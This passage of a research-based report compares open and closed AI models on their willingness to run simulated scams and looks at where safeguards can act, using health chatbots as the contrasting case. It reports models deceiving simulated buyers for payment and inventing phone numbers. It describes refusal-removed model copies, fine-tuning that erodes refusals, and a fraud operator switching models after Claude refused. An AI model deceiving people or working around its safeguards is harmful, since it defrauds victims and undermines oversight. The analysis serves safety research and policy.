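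In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected that the situation was staged, which Squire thinks may have made the models look slightly safer than they are. Most of these conversations involved Opus or Kimi, and Opus sometimes cited the obviously fictional email address in its instructions.

### Open weights or the individual model

Buyers paid in 544 of the 720 conversations with open models (76%) and in 193 of the 480 with closed ones (40%). Grok accounts for much of this gap, and excluding it raises the figure for closed models to 54%.

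The differences within each group are at least as large. Payment rates over all 120 conversations ranged from 48% to 87% among the open models and from 0% to 75% among the closed ones. GPT, a closed model, took money about as often as Qwen and much more often than Muse, both open models. In a standard breakdown of the variance, the difference between open and closed accounts for about 38% of the spread among the ten models, and differences within the two groups account for the other 62%. These percentages are rough because there are only ten models. Still, knowing which model was used would help more in predicting whether it would run this scam than knowing only whether its weights were public.

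The guarded buyer is an exception. All 50 of its payments went to open models, 46 of them to Kimi, DeepSeek or GLM. Closed models received no money from this buyer in 120 conversations.

That may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree about closed models. No closed model reached the request for money in the romance scam, while GPT and Sonnet together took 168 delivery fees. A delivery fee for a free item looks like an ordinary sale, and the models did not need an invented identity to get the easier buyers to pay. A romance scam depends on an invented person from the start and is much harder to mistake for honest business. The closed models may therefore have taken part in fraud as long as it did not require them to lie outright. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in length, tools and choice of models. Still, given the different results, *Cheap Date?*'s finding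 about the safety of frontier models should not be extended to every kind of fraud.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model more likely to help with a scam, because the same weights give much the same replies whether or not they are public. If unmodified open models are more likely to help on average, it is probably because their developers trained them differently, perhaps with less effort on refusals. Muse is evidence that a developer can release an open model that often protects the buyer. A closed model's developer can also filter requests before they reach the model, and an experiment that records only the replies cannot easily distinguish the effect of such a filter from the effect of training.

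A more serious weakness in Squire's comparison is that the same model played both the seller and the buyer. When Squire replaced Kimi with Sonnet, the victim changed as well as the scammer. A model that pays easily as a buyer will therefore look like a more successful seller. In one conversation where Muse played both roles, the seller warned the buyer about the scam, but the buyer dismissed the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions. The seller then went back to asking for money, and the buyer paid.

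Squire acknowledges the problem and proposes using one fixed model as the buyer in future. Until someone does that, the exact payment rates are less reliable than the findings that depend mostly on the seller. A different buyer would probably not have much changed Grok's refusals, Kimi's invented telephone numbers or the concessions in which Opus openly abandoned the script, because these are all in the seller's own messages.

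Even with that weakness, the experiments are good evidence that the choice of an unmodified model can determine whether a scam goes ahead. With identical instructions, Grok took no payments and DeepSeek took 104, so the application alone does not determine the harm. But a gang chooses its own model, and needs only one that can run the scam and doesn't refuse. Several of Squire's ten models met both conditions, and four of the open ones cost less than half a cent per payment to run.

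### Real victims and real losses

No real person lost money in either of the 2026 experiments. The simulated buyers wanted the furniture and had instructions about what would persuade them to pay, and the romance targets could not refuse to cooperate. The 93% payment rate among these buyers therefore does not show what share of real people would pay.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to studying real victims. It compared a model with human operators in long-running text conversations with real participants, who did not know which they were talking to. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human operators. But complying with a request in a study is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. The study also compared a model with people, not with other models, so it cannot show whether some models would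 be more dangerous than others.

The researchers also interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the gangs behind these scams have trafficked thousands of people into forced labour, and the work consists largely of text conversations. In an automated scam, models would do this work instead. If models are cheaper and more trusted than the workers, criminals have a strong reason to switch.

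Official loss figures do cover real victims. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission data showing 55,604 reports of romance scams in the first three quarters of 2025. Victims lost money in 33,914 of these cases, for a total of $1.162 billion. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that romance-scam losses rose 38% in 2025.

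These totals include scams run entirely by people. Chowdhury (2026) gives a narrower figure in *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, reporting that investment scams involving AI cost US victims more than $632 million in 2025. This figure depends on somebody noticing the AI, so the true total could be considerably higher. A victim who spent months writing to an invented woman may never learn whether a worker, a model or both wrote the replies. The reported figure could also include cases in which AI did very little, such as translating a few messages.

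None of these figures is broken down by the model the criminals used. Some of the models were certainly closed, since OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts generating romance-scam conversations. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) also describes a scam centre in Myanmar whose software used American companies' models. The loss figures therefore cannot show how much harm would disappear if developers stopped releasing open weights, or if every open model refused as reliably as Grok did.

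Losses also do not simply follow progress in language models. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) puts reported romance-scam losses across Australia at $34.3 million in 2023 and $23.6 million in 2024, a fall of about 31% in a year when the models were improving quickly. By September 2025, losses for that year had passed the 2024 total. Warnings, policing, bank checks and people's readiness to report a scam can all change the total, so neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence about AI.

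The American figures also show why success rates in a simulation are a poor guide to losses. The median loss was about $2,050, but the average among victims who lost money works out at about $34,000, so a minority must have lost far more than the median. Squire's scam ended with a fee of at most $70, and the romance experiment ended with the first request for a transfer. To predict losses, researchers would need to know which models are good at finding the few people who will pay a great deal and at keeping them paying for months.

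## Building different health services on the same model

Squire changed the model and kept the fraud the same. To measure what the application contributes, researchers have to do the opposite and run two services on the same model m:

H(m, plain health service) − H(m, health service with safeguards)

Both services are honest, so the deployer's aims are also the same. The services differ in how much accidental harm, such as bad advice to a seriously ill caller, their safeguards prevent.

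### Judging a system in its setting

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical equipment usually judge a product's safety in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. In a care home, a humanoid robot has to limit its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to disable it before they start work. AI developers mostly practise "upstream" safety, testing a model's general abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, without reference to any particular application.

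One of the three advised on an electric motor for cars, and they report that such a part is difficult to assess on its own. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel or a single motor to the rear axle, and the engineers would have to analyse every arrangement. This supports Ng's point that nobody can judge a blender by its motor. But McDermid and colleagues also want upstream tests to show how a model tends to fail, so that downstream engineers know what to look for in their own application.

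The setting also determines how much a test result matters. Jailbreaks often succeed in tens of percent of upstream tests, whereas downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. These rates aren't directly comparable for a nurse line, because few people who call about a feverish child will attempt a jailbreak.

### Telling a caller with chest pain to wait

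A downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. Suppose a man with chest pain rings the nurse line, and the line tells him to rest and see his doctor next week. Mount Sinai advises people with chest pain to seek medical care directly and not to rely on a chatbot alone, but some will ring the line anyway.

Engineers work backwards from the hazard to its possible causes. The man may have described the pain as indigestion, or the speech recogniser may have missed the word "chest". The model may have omitted a question about whether the pain had spread to his arm, or it may have detected the danger but still advised waiting. The service may have tried to transfer him to a nurse when none was free. Engineers also work forwards from each component, considering what would happen if it failed.

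They then look for a control for each cause. Whenever a caller mentions chest pain, the service could play a recorded instruction to ring the emergency number before the model replies. The deployer could give the model a fixed list of questions to ask. A nurse could review the transcript before the service advises anyone to wait.

Suppose the recorded instruction fails to play for 10% of callers who are having a heart attack, the model wrongly advises 20% of them to wait, and the nurse overlooks 25%. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is:

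0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

But all three controls depend on the same transcript. If the speech recogniser garbles the symptom in 2% of calls, and every control then fails, the chance becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025, or 1 in 40

The risk is now five times as high, and the recogniser causes about 80% of it. Even a perfect model would leave a risk of 1 in 50. The recogniser is what engineers call a single point of failure, and the remedy is a control that does not depend on it. The service could ask every caller to press 1 for chest pain or trouble breathing, because a key press bypasses both the recogniser and the model.

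### What each safeguard prevents

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a maternal-health chatbot for WhatsApp users in India that already has some of the nurse line's safeguards. The chatbot answers written questions in English, Hindi and Assamese.

The chatbot gives general information and advises people when to seek care, but it does not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. This limited scope guards against mistakes such as a confident but wrong dose, and may also affect whether medical-device rules apply. People can still ask about other things, and a service with a narrow scope can refuse too much. Experts reviewed the 17 real questions that triggered a prepared reply and judged two of the replies overcautious refusals.

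Vetted sources are meant to stop the model relying on outdated advice or on advice written for another country. In a method called retrieval, software searches a collection of approved documents and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant. The search can find the wrong passages. In the version that Jha and colleagues chose, the first five passages contained no direct answer to 26 of 100 test questions. A passage can also be on the right topic but omit the detail that matters, such as the stage of pregnancy at which a symptom becomes dangerous. According to *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), it is still unclear whether retrieval reliably improves medical answers.

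Emergency rules prevent the model from explaining away a dangerous symptom, because the model takes no part in applying them. The chatbot's software looks for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" and for messages that resemble any of 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. If it finds a match, it sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. The rules can still miss unexpected wording. To avoid false alarms from messages such as "no bleeding", the software ignores a phrase if a word such as "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. "I have not slept because of heavy bleeding" would therefore probably get past the phrase rule, although the comparison with the 22 descriptions might catch it.

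The chatbot runs a second check after the model drafts its reply. Of 450 test messages, 270 described a need for same-day or emergency care. Together, the two checks caught 239 of these and missed 31, and raised false alarms for 24 of the other 180. They caught 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of same-day cases. The first check, which runs before the model replies, produced only 103 of the 263 warnings, so without the second the chatbot would have missed most of the people who needed care.

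Handing doubtful cases to a nurse keeps the software from making the final decision on them. It does not help a caller whom the software wrongly classifies as safe, or one who gives up while waiting in the queue. Nurses also miss some serious cases. In one Hong Kong emergency department, nurses' first assessments identified 117 of 130 patients whose illness turned out to be serious (Wong and Wong, 2026, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*). A nurse who reads a reassuring summary from the software may be even more likely to miss a seriously ill patient.

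Records prevent a different failure, where a caller rings back and the next nurse knows nothing about the earlier call. They also let the deployer find out what went wrong. But they do not protect the first caller, and they contain private information that could leak, which is one reason for health-privacy rules.

Reviewing incidents helps prevent repeat mistakes. The team behind the Indian chatbot checks it every week for safety, retrieval and language failures. The team had found in earlier tests that the prepared emergency replies were only in English, so a Hindi speaker could have received a correct warning that she could not read. But review works only for mistakes that somebody notices. If a man follows the advice to wait and dies at home, the nurse line's staff may never learn of it unless someone compares the line's records with hospital and death records.

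### The ChatGPT Health study

Perhaps the best-known test of a health application is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They tested each of the 60 descriptions in 16 variants, giving 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had already rated each case's urgency on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

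ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to cases that patients could have managed at home.

The 52% error rate is not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general. All 64 responses concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, the researchers later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. The asthma errors are still worrying. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

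The study also tested a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. In one description, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal results from routine laboratory tests, although such results do not make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous. Across 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared for ten.

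The banner appears below the model's reply, and the advice was equally urgent in all 32 replies about the 27-year-old. This suggests that the fault was in the application layer. But outsiders cannot see what triggers the banner, and the trigger may itself be a model. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one product built on a closed model. They did not run that model without the product's instructions and filters, so their results cannot show how much of the danger came from the application.

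*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models outside ChatGPT Health on the same 60 descriptions. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, where they had to choose one of four letters. The share rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten versions with a single letter.

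The experiment shows how much a deployer's choices can change the results of one model. GPT-5.3 Instant matched the physicians' judgement in 74% of its free answers to the rewritten descriptions and in 87% of its single-letter answers. It reached 90% in one run with an added instruction to consider separately how serious and how urgent a condition was. Some of the difference between the free and single-letter answers may come from the scoring and not from the advice, because the free answers that counted as errors usually advised same-day care, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if a reading was high.

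### The same model with and without safeguards

The ideal experiment would build a nurse line on one open-weight model, use it to answer real calls, and add the safeguards one at a time. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but a few studies have done part of it.

Wong and Wong used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 to assess 236 real cases from the Hong Kong emergency department. One version had only instructions, while the other also retrieved triage guidelines and similar past cases. Retrieval raised agreement with experienced nurses on a five-level scale from 54% to 80%. It reduced the number of patients the model rated much too urgent from 68 to 30, but the number it rated not urgent enough hardly changed, from four to three. The cases came from nurses' notes, which already included measurements such as blood pressure. A nurse line would have to get its information from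 a worried caller, and the system took a minute per case, which is a long time for a caller to wait in silence.

Jha and colleagues tested retrieval and emergency rules separately and together, though on a closed model, GPT-4 Turbo. They ran 781 real questions through four versions of the chatbot, and another model graded the answers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). For flagging emergencies, the plain model scored 1.20. Retrieval alone left the score almost unchanged at 1.22, emergency rules alone improved it to 1.14, and both together gave 1.12. These differences are small, and the grading model's correctness scores matched the experts' scores less closely than the experts' scores matched one another. But the pattern fits the Hong Kong result, in which better sources made the advice more accurate but did little to reduce missed emergencies.

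The closest comparison between an open and a closed model concerns mental health. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) added the same safety layer to the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B and the closed GPT-5-chat. A small classifier reads each message together with the earlier conversation, and a second model checks anything it flags. If the second model confirms a risk of suicide or violence, the layer gives the main model a protocol to follow in its reply, without changing the main model's weights.

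The researchers simulated conversations with patients. When the layer first confirmed a risk, they split the conversation into two versions, one with the layer guiding the reply and one without the layer. Psychologists who did not know there were two versions judged whether the model had responded properly, for instance by asking about the danger and offering suitable crisis contacts.

| Model | Without the layer | With the layer | Improvement |
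|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 points |
| GPT-5-chat (closed) | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 points |
| Difference between models | 34.6 points | 1.0 point | |

The choice of model appears to matter a great deal without the layer but hardly matters with it, so how much the model adds to the danger depends on the application around it.

The exact figures are uncertain, and GPT-5-chat's rate without the layer could plausibly be from 28% to 86%. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a company with an interest in the field. The layer missed the risk in about 8% of the dangerous conversations, where it could not have helped. It raised false alarms in about 15% of the safe ones, and the study did not measure how these would affect users. Part of the improvement may come from the two extra models inside the layer, so a better application can itself mean using more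 models.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a loop that checks a draft answer and revises it. If the answer still fails after several attempts, the system uses a fallback or refers the case onwards. The share of unsafe answers fell from 19.7% to 2.8%.

### What the deployer inherits

A safeguard can correct only the problems it detects, and the deployer inherits the rest from the developer, although the results for Qwen may suggest that a good application can make up for almost any weakness in the model.

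Some inherited weaknesses are easy to fix. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 questions from real patients to four models instructed only to be helpful assistants. Three closed models clearly recommended seeing a professional in 88% to 89% of their answers, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 did so in 74%. The nurse line could probably close that gap by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

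A gap in medical knowledge or judgement is harder to fix, because the deployer may not know about it. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* found that both models had limited ability to detect serious diseases causing lower back pain. An emergency rule could send these patients to a doctor, but only if its author knew which symptoms the model tended to overlook.

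Models can also fail to detect missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested this on reports of patient-safety incidents. The strongest open models classified complete reports about as accurately as mid-range closed ones, but scored as low as 36.5% on detecting missing information. A nurse line built on such a model might give good advice about the symptoms a caller mentions but fail to ask about a more important one that the caller left out. A specialised medical model may not solve this, since those in *PSEBench* were no more accurate than small general-purpose models and were particularly weak at handling missing information.

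Inherited flaws are more serious when many services share a model. Suppose a model fails to recognise 10% of dangerous asthma attacks. If two nurse lines used different models with this failure rate and their errors were independent, 1% of these patients would get the wrong advice from both. If both lines used the same model and it always failed on the same patients, 10% would get the wrong advice from both, and a second opinion wouldn't help them. McDermid and colleagues warn that such a flaw may remain in both services even if their deployers have fine-tuned the model or added retrieval. Different models trained on the same data may also have similar weaknesses. A model is also a poor check on its own advice, because it may repeat its errors.

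Deployers can also weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, even on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect in seven chat models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that used LoRA, a method that needs little compute. The share of harmful requests that the models carried out typically rose by 22 percentage points. Data for a narrow task, such as solving mathematics problems, usually changed the share by only a few points, although one model's share rose by 23 to 35 points.

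Transcripts of well-handled nurse calls probably resemble the riskier kind of data, because they contain varied requests and helpful replies. Narrow medical data can also be risky. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on medical exam questions weakened its refusals, and proposes a method that preserves more of them but slightly reduces medical accuracy. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested ready-made medical models and found that safety had worsened in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved in UltraMedical.

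Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed could change the share of harmful requests a model carried out by as much as 26 percentage points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and data, some runs preserved the refusals and others weakened them. A deployer therefore has to test the copy of the model that will answer the calls, rather than rely on someone else's test of a model fine-tuned the same way.

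The nurse line might not notice the damage in normal use. Few callers ask what dose would be lethal, and a model that has become more willing to answer can still give excellent advice about fevers. The deployer could avoid the problem by adapting the service with instructions and retrieval, without changing the weights. If it does fine-tune the model, it needs to test it on harmful requests as well as medical questions. A separate filter for requests about self-harm would still work if the model's refusals had weakened.

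## Where safeguards can act once the weights are public

Application safeguards like those on the nurse line work when the deployer wants them or when someone such as a regulator or insurer can make the deployer keep them. In a scam, the deployer is the adversary, and nobody can make it keep safeguards.

A safeguard against the scam therefore has to be somewhere the gang can't easily change it. There are several such places between the training data and the victim's bank, though safeguards at many of them only delay the gang or raise its costs.

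| Point in the chain | Who controls it | Does it survive download? | In the phone scam | In the nurse line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Yes, though retraining can restore what is missing | Little effect, because the scam needs only ordinary conversation | Heavy filtering could remove medical knowledge that the line needs |
| Refusal training | Developer, then anyone with the weights | Only until someone removes it | The gang removes it or picks a model that complies | Some protection if a caller asks for something dangerous |
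| Decision to release | Developer | No, because nobody can recall the copies | A delay postpones access to one model | Time for testing before the line adopts the model |
| Website that stores weights | Host | No, existing copies keep working | Can make altered copies harder to find | Can carry warnings and corrected versions |
| Service that runs the model | Host | No, it covers only the host's customers | Can spot the gang and close its account | Can supply filters and logs |
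| Application | Deployer | No, the deployer adds it afterwards | The gang leaves the safeguards out | Emergency rules, vetted sources, nurses |
| Telephone network | Phone companies | Does not depend on the weights | Can flag a false number or block calls | Helps patients trust a call back |
| Payment | Bank | Does not depend on the weights | Can hold the transfer | None |

### Refusals and recalls

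Copies of open-weight models with their refusals removed are common. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts don't measure crime, and some people have legitimate reasons to want these models, such as simulating a terrorist attack for police training or doing security research.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Most users of the altered model then don't need to know how to alter one, so making refusals harder to remove is of limited use unless it stops the most capable person willing to share a copy.

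Refusals are more useful in the nurse line. A caller who asks for a lethal dose reaches the model only by telephone and cannot change its weights, so the refusals stay in place unless the deployer has weakened them.

A developer also cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If OpenAI published a corrected gpt-oss, the nurse line would have to notice and install it, and the scam operation would install it only if it made the scams work better.

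### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to recover later. To test this, EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Software searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The stronger of two filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

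The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for over ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. The filtered models also performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks.

Two later experiments filtered out medicine, the nurse line's subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it from the training data while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences of medicine. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting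 medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, it was only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th.

The filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It answered common health questions correctly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

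*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that made the model worse at medical text. Bringing a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Filtering increases the amount of text needed to teach a model what its developer left out, but anyone with enough text and computing power can still do so.

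The models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, some of which have hundreds of billions of weights. There is some reason to expect filtering to work on those too. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same for models that process proteins instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger ones, without making them worse at other proteins.

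But Casper and colleagues cite research by OpenAI staff in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the one widely used model on which it has been tried. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, and developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

An application can also supply dangerous information that the developer filtered out of the model's training data. EleutherAI found that its filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had retrieved it. None of the defences it tested withstood an attack that combined retrieval with fine-tuning. Someone still has to find the information, however, which may be the hard part for an amateur.

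### Why filtering would not stop the scam

If a developer used Rathi and Radford's medical filter on the model behind both telephone services, the nurse line would become useless or dangerous, while the scam would continue almost unchanged.

Filtering the training data for scams would do little to prevent them, because scams rely on ordinary conversation. Texts about dangerous pathogens use technical words that are rare elsewhere, so a list of terms finds most of them, but a scam call uses the same words as a real call from a bank, and a romance scam uses the same words as a love letter. A model learns to reassure and persuade people by training on novels, advertisements, customer-service transcripts and millions of private arguments on the internet.

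Much of the text that is openly about scams consists of warnings, so removing it from the training data would probably make a model worse at recognising fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month.

A particular scam depends on facts such as the victim's name and bank, which are not in the training data. The scammers supply these facts in the instructions, and filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information supplied that way.

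Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data builds durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Persuasion is a general skill, so it probably resembles these tendencies, though the experiments described here did not try to remove it.

### GLM-5.3 and the decision to release

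The developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

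Z.ai had not fully planned for GLM-5.3's skill at building working attacks. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same pretrained model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, while the best closed models scored 76.5% to 78%. Filtering the pretraining data might not have prevented this, because the model developed the skill by practising on tasks. A developer that cannot predict what its training will produce has to test the finished model, and delaying the release gives it time to do so.

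The delay also gave defenders time. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Repairing a flaw protects a project's users whichever model an attacker has downloaded. Two weeks is a short time for this, because maintainers have to check each report, write a repair and persuade users to install it.

After the delay, Z.ai published the weights, and the model's page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

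People disagree about whether releasing such a model is reckless. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best would make attacks considerably worse. The DeepLearning.AI article says the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites tests by the American and British AI safety institutes in which Kimi K3, another open-weight model, achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 on average. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so its failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

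Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but its developer, Z.ai, co-wrote their framework and so is partly assessing itself. They are still right that a developer can choose among many kinds of release, from access for vetted researchers to downloads for approved users, before it makes the weights public, which nobody can reverse.

A staged release would do much less about the telephone scam. It gives software companies time to repair a flaw, which they can do in two weeks, but the scam relies on a retired man's trust in his bank, which nobody can patch. The gang also already has other models that will make the call.

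### Hosts

Tse and colleagues think that once a developer has released the weights, hosts and deployers are the main parties still able to carry out identity checks and monitoring. How much a host can do depends on the service it provides.

A website that stores weights can remove models altered for harmful purposes, or restrict who downloads them. This makes the models harder to find, but people can still use existing copies and upload them elsewhere. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites such as Hugging Face took altered models down. Licences also do little to prevent misuse, because people often leave out the terms that forbid certain uses when they upload modified copies.

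A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can do more, because every request passes through its computers. It can filter requests, review accounts and close them, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But hosts may not do this. In Squire's marketplace experiment, the open models ran at independent hosting companies, and most of their conversations still ended in payment. The test was short, though, and a host might have noticed a real gang after several weeks.

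Other companies rent out bare computers and let customers install whatever they like. Such a company may know who is paying, but it usually does not read the inputs to a customer's model, so it can't tell a scam operation from any other customer running a large program.

The gang can avoid hosts altogether if its own hardware can run the model, which depends heavily on the model's size. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. Compressed to 4 bits, they still need about 380 gigabytes, far more than any ordinary computer's graphics card can hold. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the open models that ran Squire's scam, needs about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on a good gaming card. Hosts therefore have more influence over crimes that require the largest models, such as sophisticated hacking, than over scams that a medium-sized model can run.

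### What monitoring catches

In the three months before October 2025, OpenAI banned scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its finances. A legitimate company might do the same, but some of the centre's workers also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. Another group sent one of its text messages to an OpenAI investigator, who could then follow the scam from the victim's side.

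The bans did not end the scams. According to OpenAI, large scam centres very often try to start again and change some of their habits to avoid detection. They could also switch to a downloaded model. These groups used ChatGPT even though open-weight models were already available, which suggests that a hosted service was more convenient or worked better for them. Monitoring can take away that advantage. OpenAI can report only the operations it found, so its cases do not show what share it missed.

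In *Operation ASTERIX* (2026), the security company Rapid7 describes finding a cryptocurrency fraud's server, whose files the operator had left open to the public. The operator had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to tidy a list of over 100,000 Polish telephone numbers and to run software that checked which numbers belonged to customers of a cryptocurrency exchange.

Rapid7 found no evidence that the gang called everyone on the list. One of the gang's control panels recorded 20 searches for information about targets and six fraudulent emails in about two weeks, which suggests that people handled the calls one at a time. Claude prepared the list, and there is no sign that it spoke to any victims.

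Claude helped with the lists, which resemble ordinary data processing, but refused to disguise a fake version of a well-known wallet program. The operator then turned to Kimi, which also resisted part of the job. Rapid7 could not establish whether Kimi eventually complied. The operator lost time to the refusals but did not give up.

### Telephone networks and banks

Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but a scam also needs telephone numbers, messaging accounts and somewhere to receive the money. The operation Rapid7 found depended on internet addresses, an email service, a telephone system and Telegram accounts as well as AI. Any company that provides one of these other services can interfere with a scam without knowing whether the gang uses a model or which one.

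Call authentication checks whether a caller is entitled to use the number shown on the victim's screen. In the United States and some other countries, the caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature that indicates this, and the recipient's company checks it. If the scam operation makes its calls appear to come from the bank, the signature will be missing or weak, and the recipient's company can block the call or show a warning. The signature does not depend on the voice, so the check works equally well whether the caller is a person, a recording or a model.

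Call signing works only against false numbers. A gang that rents a number legitimately can get a valid signature for a scam call. Signatures can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment, and they do not cover scams on WhatsApp. Victims who are expecting a call may also not care what number it comes from. To seem genuine, the operation that Rapid7 found first emailed the target a case number, which the caller then quoted.

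Telephone companies can also look for unusual traffic, such as one customer making thousands of short calls. This should work better against a fully automated scam than against a few people who choose their targets carefully. Scammers can respond by spreading the calls over more numbers, but they have to pay for each number.

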